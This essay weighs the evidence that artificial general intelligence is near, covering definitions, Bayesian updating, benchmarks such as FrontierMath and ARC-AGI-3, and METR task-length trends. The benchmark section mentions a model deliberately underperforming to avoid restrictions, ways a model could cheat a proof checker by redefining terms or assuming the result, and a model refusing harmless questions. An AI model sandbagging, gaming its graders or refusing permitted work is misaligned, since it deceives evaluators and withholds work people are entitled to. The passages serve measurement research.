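# What counts as evidence that artificial general intelligence is near

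## What "close to AGI" means and what counts as evidence for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, recounts that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. The term then served mainly as a contrast with existing programs, which were "narrow" in the sense that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes: one filtered spam, another read postcodes, and no program did both. Today some people think AGI is decades away, some think it is a few years away, and some think it is already here. They often argue from the same facts, such as test scores, employment figures, the computing power used in training, or researchers' opinions. Whether any of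 these is evidence depends on what the speaker means by "AGI" and by "close".

In September 2026, two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, or nearly had. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

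Brockman and Huang had both been vaguer elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman guessed that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". When a reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal force) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Huang had already announced AGI in March and had described the milestone as senseless on an earnings call in August, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

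### The main families of definition

The best-known definition is economic. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the Astra launch with that wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, and note that it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many of them make "most". If plumbing and nursing count, a system without a capable body is far from meeting the definition, whatever its test scores. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a version that is easier to apply, in which employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. In early 2026, before Astra, Todd judged that AI clearly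 failed it.

Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework replaces the single line with two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. The performance levels are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman, and Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult. The framework rated the language models of its time as "Emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) explains that the framework listed no existing system as "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

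A system can be high on one axis and low on the other. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality alone as decisive. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because that year's language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

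A third family of definitions uses the human mind as its template. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and ask how a system compares with a broad sample of adults on each. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric definition, which also belongs to this family, requires the versatility of a well-educated adult. A company might employ a system that forgets everything overnight if it is fast and cheap enough, but under these definitions speed and low cost don't make up for poor memory. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

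The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills outside its training data, and his ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test this. On this view, the skills a system already has are weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce them by supplying enough examples. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire Internet. In his view, it would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better.

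People can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. Suppose a system writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions better than most professionals, but needed trillions of words of training and keeps no lasting memory of its past work. It might satisfy an economic definition, at least for office work. It fails the cognitive definition on memory and Chollet's on efficiency, and its place on DeepMind's scale depends on how many other tasks one tests.

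Aguilera Briones applied the same exercise to a real claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on position on a scale of capabilities, psychometric profile or learning efficiency. The economic definition gave no verdict because it requires evidence that AI is replacing labour, and the claim supplied none. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and Aguilera Briones scored everything alone, so the verdicts are provisional and some may already be out of date. The disagreement between the definitions is a more durable result because they measure different things.

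Toner explains that the choice of definition matters more than it used to because AI abilities have turned out to be very uneven. Years could pass between when a system meets the easiest definition and when one meets the hardest. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

### A small gap and a short wait

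"Close" also has two meanings. It can refer to the gap between what AI does now and what the definition requires, or to the time until AI meets the definition. Toner makes this distinction in a footnote, saying that one can think superintelligence is conceptually far from today's systems and have no idea how many years away it is.

If progress ran at a known and steady speed, we could calculate the wait for AGI by dividing the remaining gap in capability by that speed. But the parts that remain may be the hard parts. Suppose that a system matches people on nine of the ten faculties, but the tenth, say long-term memory, needs an idea that no one has had. No one can predict how long that will take, even though only one faculty is missing. Test scores can mislead in the same way. If systems master the easy questions first, a climb from 10% to 90% in two years does not mean that 100% is three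 months away. Progress can also slow for reasons unrelated to the remaining problem. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation.

A forecaster who looks only at the size of the gap between current AI and AGI may also expect too long a wait. If AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, they could close a wide gap quickly. Measurements of what AI can do today help show how wide the gap is, but predicting when it will close also requires a rate of progress and some reason to think that rate will hold.

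### Three stages, and which of them each kind of evidence observes

Even a forecaster who has settled on a definition has to say what is supposed to happen on the date. Sarma and colleagues, whose report language models mostly drafted under the direction and checking of human researchers, distinguish three stages:

- **Capability exists.** Some system can do the thing for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
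- **Capability is deployed.** People use it in widely available products or in their ordinary work.
- **Society changes.** Effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

The RAND report notes that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 can both be right, because they have different stages in mind. The wording of a question can change which stage a forecast refers to without anyone noticing. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116.

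The time between stages is disputed. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But software spreads over the Internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, might help deploy itself.

Most of the usual evidence comes from the first stage or from before it.

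| Kind of evidence | What one observes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores; length of tasks completed | Performance on chosen tasks under test conditions | Capability exists |
| Comparison with human cognition | Performance on separate mental faculties, or likeness to brain activity | Capability exists |
| Trials on paid professional work | Whether judges accept the output as good enough | Capability exists, in conditions closer to deployment |
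| Scaling laws; comparison with the brain's computing power | Resources that go into training, and errors in predicting text | Before the first stage; forecasters infer capability from them |
| Speed-up of AI research | Use of AI inside the laboratories that build it | Deployment, in a handful of firms |
| Employment and productivity | Jobs, wages and output | Society changes |
| Market prices | What investors expect to earn | None directly; expectations about the later stages |
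| Expert surveys | What respondents believe | None directly; beliefs about whichever stage the question describes |

Evidence about one stage is also not always good evidence about another. If AI visibly replaced workers across the economy, it would have to be able to do their work. But flat employment figures do not show that it lacks this ability, because firms may not have adopted it yet, or may have adopted it poorly. Flat employment is therefore fairly good evidence about the third stage but poor evidence about the first. Training inputs are comparatively easy to measure, but, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the same amount of computation can produce systems of quite different ability.

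### How much an observation should move an opinion

An observation is evidence that AGI is near if it is more probable in a world where AGI is near than in a world where it is far. The number that expresses this is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if AGI is near, divided by its probability if AGI is far. "Near" has to mean something definite for this to work, for example that some system will meet the charter's definition within five years. The rule, which is Bayes' theorem in its simplest form, is then

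odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. She then learns of a result that she considers three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far. Her odds become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

Suppose there are 100 possible worlds, 20 in which AGI is near and 80 in which it is far. The result appears in 60% of the near worlds and 20% of the far ones, which gives the ratio of three. That is 12 near worlds and 16 far ones. She knows she is in one of these 28, so the probability that AGI is near is 12 out of 28, or about 43%. She should still think AGI is slightly more likely to be far, because she started with four times as many far worlds as near ones.

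Anyone who plans to raise an estimate when a test succeeds has to be ready to lower it when the test fails. By the same count, if she had looked for the result and not found it, 8 near worlds and 64 far ones would have remained, and her probability would have dropped to 8 in 72, or 11%.

Now suppose the result had a 90% chance of appearing in either kind of world. It would appear in 18 of the 20 near worlds and 72 of the 80 far ones. Of those 90 worlds, 18 are near, so her estimate stays at 20%. A new model that beats the record on a popular test can be a real technical achievement without changing anyone's estimate, if everyone expected some model to do it that year.

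Huang's announcement is an example of this. He had made the same announcement six months earlier, and he sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. He would be about as likely to say this if AGI were far away as if it were near, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Brockman's statement may deserve slightly more weight, since he sees OpenAI's unreleased work, but he too was speaking at a product launch.

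These ratios are judgements, because no one can count how often a given test result preceded AGI in the past. Two people can accept the same observation and start from the same 20%, yet end up far apart because only one of them thinks the result would be surprising if AGI were still far off. The ratio also depends on how AGI is defined. A machine's proof of a famous theorem is good evidence about its reasoning, but much weaker evidence about whether an employer would prefer the machine to an office manager.

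One partial remedy is to write down in advance what would be surprising. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. They argue that either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. They attach no likelihood ratios to these triggers, but the logic is the same, since someone with long timelines would not expect to see them soon.

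### Doubts about the question itself

All of this assumes that evidence could settle whether AGI is near. Aguilera Briones doubts this, drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts. These are terms, mostly from politics, art and morality, that are used to describe and evaluate something at the same time. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply them, and more facts don't resolve the disagreement. "Intelligence" seems to be such a term, because calling a system intelligent is partly praise, and rival camps value different things in it. For example, in 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, and further demonstrations could not have settled that.

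Aguilera Briones does not claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that every side recognises some example as genuine. An ordinary human adult is the obvious candidate, and much of the literature treats people as the reference point. But Bach asks for something that learns better than people do, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level is arbitrary.

Toner reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the technology. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which is easy to point at from far away. For twenty years, "AGI" was a clear enough name for systems much more capable and general than any that existed. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the term now means different things to different people. On her account, progress has made the target look vaguer.

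I think these arguments succeed against the bare word.

Evidence that AGI is near is easier to assess when the hypothesis includes a definition and a date. For example, "An employer will prefer an AI for almost any job by 2032" will turn out true or false, and observations can make it more or less probable in the meantime. But evidence for this hypothesis is little help in judging whether AGI is near under another definition, such as a system that learns as efficiently as a child.

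Toner proposes replacing the word with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Each of these can replace "AGI" in the arithmetic above. AI Snake Oil's 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* denies that crossing any such threshold would be a turning point. It argues that AGI marks no discontinuity in what AI systems are like or in their effects, so a company's declaration gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. This claim about how the first of RAND's stages leads to the third could prove wrong if large economic effects followed within months of a new capability, in which case the electrification of factories would have been a poor guide.

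## Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually reported as a single percentage. Benchmark scores are the most familiar evidence about AGI, and they have risen very fast. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026.

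Taking these numbers at face value, as a sign that little is left to do, means accepting the assumptions added at each of several steps between choosing the questions and publishing the figure.

### From a question to a percentage

Tier 4 began as 50 problems that professional mathematicians developed for the research group Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite final answer so that a computer can check it, whereas most research mathematics requires a proof. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of mathematical ability assumes that a system good at finding checkable answers also has a mathematician's other skills, and treating it as a measure of general ability assumes much more.

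HLE's organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The first scores were therefore bound to be low whatever the models' general level, so 8% is a poor baseline for measuring progress. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) warns that an employer can learn almost nothing from a high score about how a model would handle project management or customer service.

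Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that its problems can take experts weeks. Solving one does not show that a model can do any task that takes an expert weeks. A person may be slow to solve the problem because the key theorem is obscure, but a model that has read most of the published literature may recall it at once.

Testers then connect the model to a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI's harness, for example, lets the model run Python with mathematical libraries. The score therefore measures the model and its harness together, and tools can make a large difference. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

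FrontierMath awards a point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, as Our World in Data notes. This assumes that a correct answer comes from sound reasoning and that the answer key is right, but the key was often wrong. Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The changes affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% compares scores on two different versions of the test. The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

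The final percentage is less precise than it looks because Tier 4 has at most 43 problems after the removals, each worth more than two percentage points. When GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on the original version, it solved one more problem than the next-best model.

### Why a harder test follows

Benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this process through MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would earn 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. Once all the leading models were within a few points of that limit, companies stopped reporting MMLU scores, and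 the test's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped create HLE as a harder replacement. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

Researchers had not agreed beforehand that a certain score on a certain test would count as AGI, so declining to treat a high score as proof of AGI is not moving the goalposts, as critics sometimes claim. The AGI Society notes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Benchmark designers mostly want to tell current models apart, so they look for tasks that those models fail. A later model that passes has overcome the weaknesses known when the test was written, but it may have others that nobody thought to test.

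Designers also need tasks that are easy to grade. Lee points out that most benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while much real work is not. At work, one task depends on another, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. A harder exam of the same type still doesn't test how a system handles these conditions.

Saturation is most informative when someone had a good reason to expect that the test would hold out. ARC-AGI is the best example.

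### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so knowledge of earlier puzzles should help very little. Language models that were only made larger did poorly for years, and scores rose only when developers built models that reason at length before answering. This counts in the test's favour, because the higher scores reflected a real change in what models could do.

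The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version of the benchmark, which replaces puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to experiment, infer the rules and the goal, and then carry out a plan, over several levels of increasing difficulty.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

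score for a level = (moves by the median human ÷ moves by the AI)²

If the human needed 10 moves and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. If the AI needed 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, a cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the human, and an unfinished level scores zero.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but an ordinary person would score well below that. The designers had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two finished every level. The median also covers only the people who completed the level in question. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

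In March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

Those two figures differ mainly because of how much the model could remember. OpenAI had examined the official harness in July and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

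ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups, which *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort setting. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

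ARC Prize had good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. Earlier in the year, researchers at Duke University had built one for a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so much of the skill evidently lay in the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no game strategy. It gives the model a memory that OpenAI's products normally have, and the human players also kept their train of thought between moves. For a comparison with people, 99.9% therefore seems the fairer number. The 62.7% is still informative because it shows how much worse Astra did when it had to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under those conditions too.

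Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even on games that an AI could finish. Because that expectation was wrong, the result is evidence for anyone who shares Chollet's definition. The evidence is limited, though, because the formula counts only moves within the game, not the trillions of words in a model's training or the computation between moves. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

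ARC Prize has said since the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had also written, in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human". These statements are consistent under its full definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite end, which many human skills lack.

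### What raises a score and what lowers it

Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. It raises scores because the model can recall answers it should have to work out. Google's Gemini 3 showed signs of contamination on an earlier ARC-AGI test. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no colour key in the prompt, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the code ARC-AGI uses. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material, although this doesn't show that it included the private test puzzles.

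A rebuilt test gives a better idea of how much memory raises a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security benchmark, but the company also made a fresh version because past exposure might have helped the model. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39% on the new version. Some of the 61-point drop may be due to harder tasks, so it is best read as an upper limit on what memory contributed.

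Testers can also keep some questions secret and compare a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems in the three easier tiers and 42% of the withheld ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the withheld ones. If OpenAI had trained on its copies, the model should have scored higher on the accessible problems in both comparisons. The results don't show that pattern, but Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

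Training a model for a particular benchmark can raise its score even if the test questions never leak. A developer can have a model repeatedly invent puzzles in the benchmark's style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the real test is new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, whether by accident or design. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes this method harder to use but doesn't rule it out.

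A model can also raise its score by cheating, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists ways to do this even in mathematics where a computer checks the proof. A submission could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivially true, prove a statement that merely resembles the theorem, or assume the result as an axiom. The paper's checker therefore runs outside the model's reach, compares every definition with a trusted copy and replays the whole proof. Most benchmarks can't be protected this thoroughly because their tasks lack such an exact standard of success.

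Other problems lower scores, including faulty answer keys, harnesses that don't retain earlier information, and refusals. In May 2026, readers could easily have mistaken GPT-5.5's 0.43% for evidence that models of its type could hardly learn new games. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on a test of harmless, elementary questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points on the paper's strictest measure. A model might also answer badly on purpose, for example if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions, and its score would look the same as if it lacked the ability. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it appears, unless someone has tried hard to get a better one.

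Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. When it is weak, a score can overstate or understate that ability, even without leaks or cheating. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. All three versions of ARC-AGI are meant to measure how well a system adapts to novelty, but in ARC Prize's *Results*, Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 89% on the first, 57.5% on the second and 0.42% on the third. Anyone who concluded from the first score that the model adapts well to novelty would have been badly wrong about the games in the third version.

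### Ceiling and floor

Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, what it can do at least once in several tries, from its floor, what it does every time. Suppose a model answers a question six times and is right five times. Its accuracy on a single try is 5/6, or 83%. Now draw four of its six answers at random. At least three of them must be right, so by the ceiling measure the model scores 100%. There are 15 ways to draw four answers from six, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong answer. The chance that all four are right is 5/15, so its floor is 33%. In general, with *c* correct answers out of *n* and *k* draws, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*,

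ceiling = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)  and  floor = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Humanity's First Exam applies this to 544 simple prompts. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. The prompts come in families of four, an original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model must give 16 correct answers, four to each prompt. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and each had a ceiling of 100% per family. Their floor, the share of families passed, averaged 86%. Small differences between models grow under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the floor.

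The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly failed consistently rather than at random. It solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four. It nearly always failed the same few prompts, even though it solved others that were almost identical. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model consistently failed and half from answers that changed from run to run.

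These figures don't show that people are more reliable. Human testers, who worked without calculators and answered each prompt only once, got 90.8% of the original prompts right, less than the best models did. The prompts were also chosen because they had tripped up at least one earlier model, so floors on everyday questions should be higher.

The models differed most clearly from people in which questions they got wrong. The testers did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did the opposite. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to help on visual questions. When the testers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its floor fell by 42 points on mathematical prompts but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench*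 (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses.

Poor perception counts directly against a system under definitions of AGI modelled on the human mind. Under an economic definition, a system's weakest abilities matter because jobs consist of many steps. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't catch its own mistakes, would complete 50 steps in a row only 36% of the time. This is one reason researchers also measure the length of the tasks that AI can finish.

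### Open problems as tests

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The most famous example in mathematics is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, which was proved with AI in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof by Levent Alpöge, dated 20 November, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Results like this show that AI does more than repeat what it has read, though a new proof may still combine known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that human mathematicians often work this way too, and that experts may need time to judge how new an idea is.

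The weakness of such evidence is that much goes unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao observed that laboratories announce their successes but not their failures. Readers therefore can't tell whether a solved problem took ten attempts or ten thousand. Laboratories also often leave out the cost and the amount of human help.

FrontierMath Erdős records failures as well as successes on one group of problems. Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 that were still open in August 2026 and he considered important and difficult. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in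 total, Astra solved five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that such breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon".

The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The benchmark will also lose its main advantage over time. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so testers will have to drop that problem when they compare models.

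A perfect score here would not settle whether a system's abilities are broad. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can easily check a proof, so a system can fail many times in private and needs to succeed only once. A solved problem therefore shows the best a system can do. The achievements also came from different systems. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof OpenAI announced concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Astra disproved one of Bloom's 68 problems by itself, for $218, but it passed only 74% of the families of visual questions in Humanity's First Exam.

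## The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress in hours instead of percentages. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike a benchmark score, which stops at 100%, a time horizon can keep growing as long as someone supplies longer tasks.

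METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, though people often take it to mean how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

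Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software work. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. A program scores each task.

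METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the longer tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It paid bonuses for finishing and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5.

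Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and the fit supplies *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is simpler when written as odds:

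odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and its results imply a β of about 1. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so tasks must be about a quarter as long, or 15 minutes, which is the 80% horizon Kwa and colleagues reported. By the same formula, 99% success would require tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

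The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success falls off gradually as tasks get longer. One reason for the gradual decline is that tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Slightly shorter tasks would still include many that it always fails.

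### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days, 95% confidence interval 171 to 249) across 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. Among the 2024 models alone, the doubling time appeared to be three to four months, but there were too few of them to be sure.

Later models fit the faster rate. GPT-5 reached a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of that year, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, and it then built harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November,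 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

The 59-minute and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. The increase amounts to just under five doublings in the 20 months between the two reports, or about one every four months, which is close to METR's figure. If task length had kept doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached only about 7 hours. Anyone who expected that slower trend to continue has good reason to revise that view, at least for tasks of this kind.

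The faster rate could still be temporary. In early 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* linked it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Developers were quickly increasing their spending on this method, and the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the method made up a large share of their computing budgets. The November figure doesn't yet show a slowdown.

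### Extending the trend

To extrapolate, one counts the doublings between today's horizon and a longer one, then multiplies by the doubling time:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ 27 hours)

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. A working year is about 2,000.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
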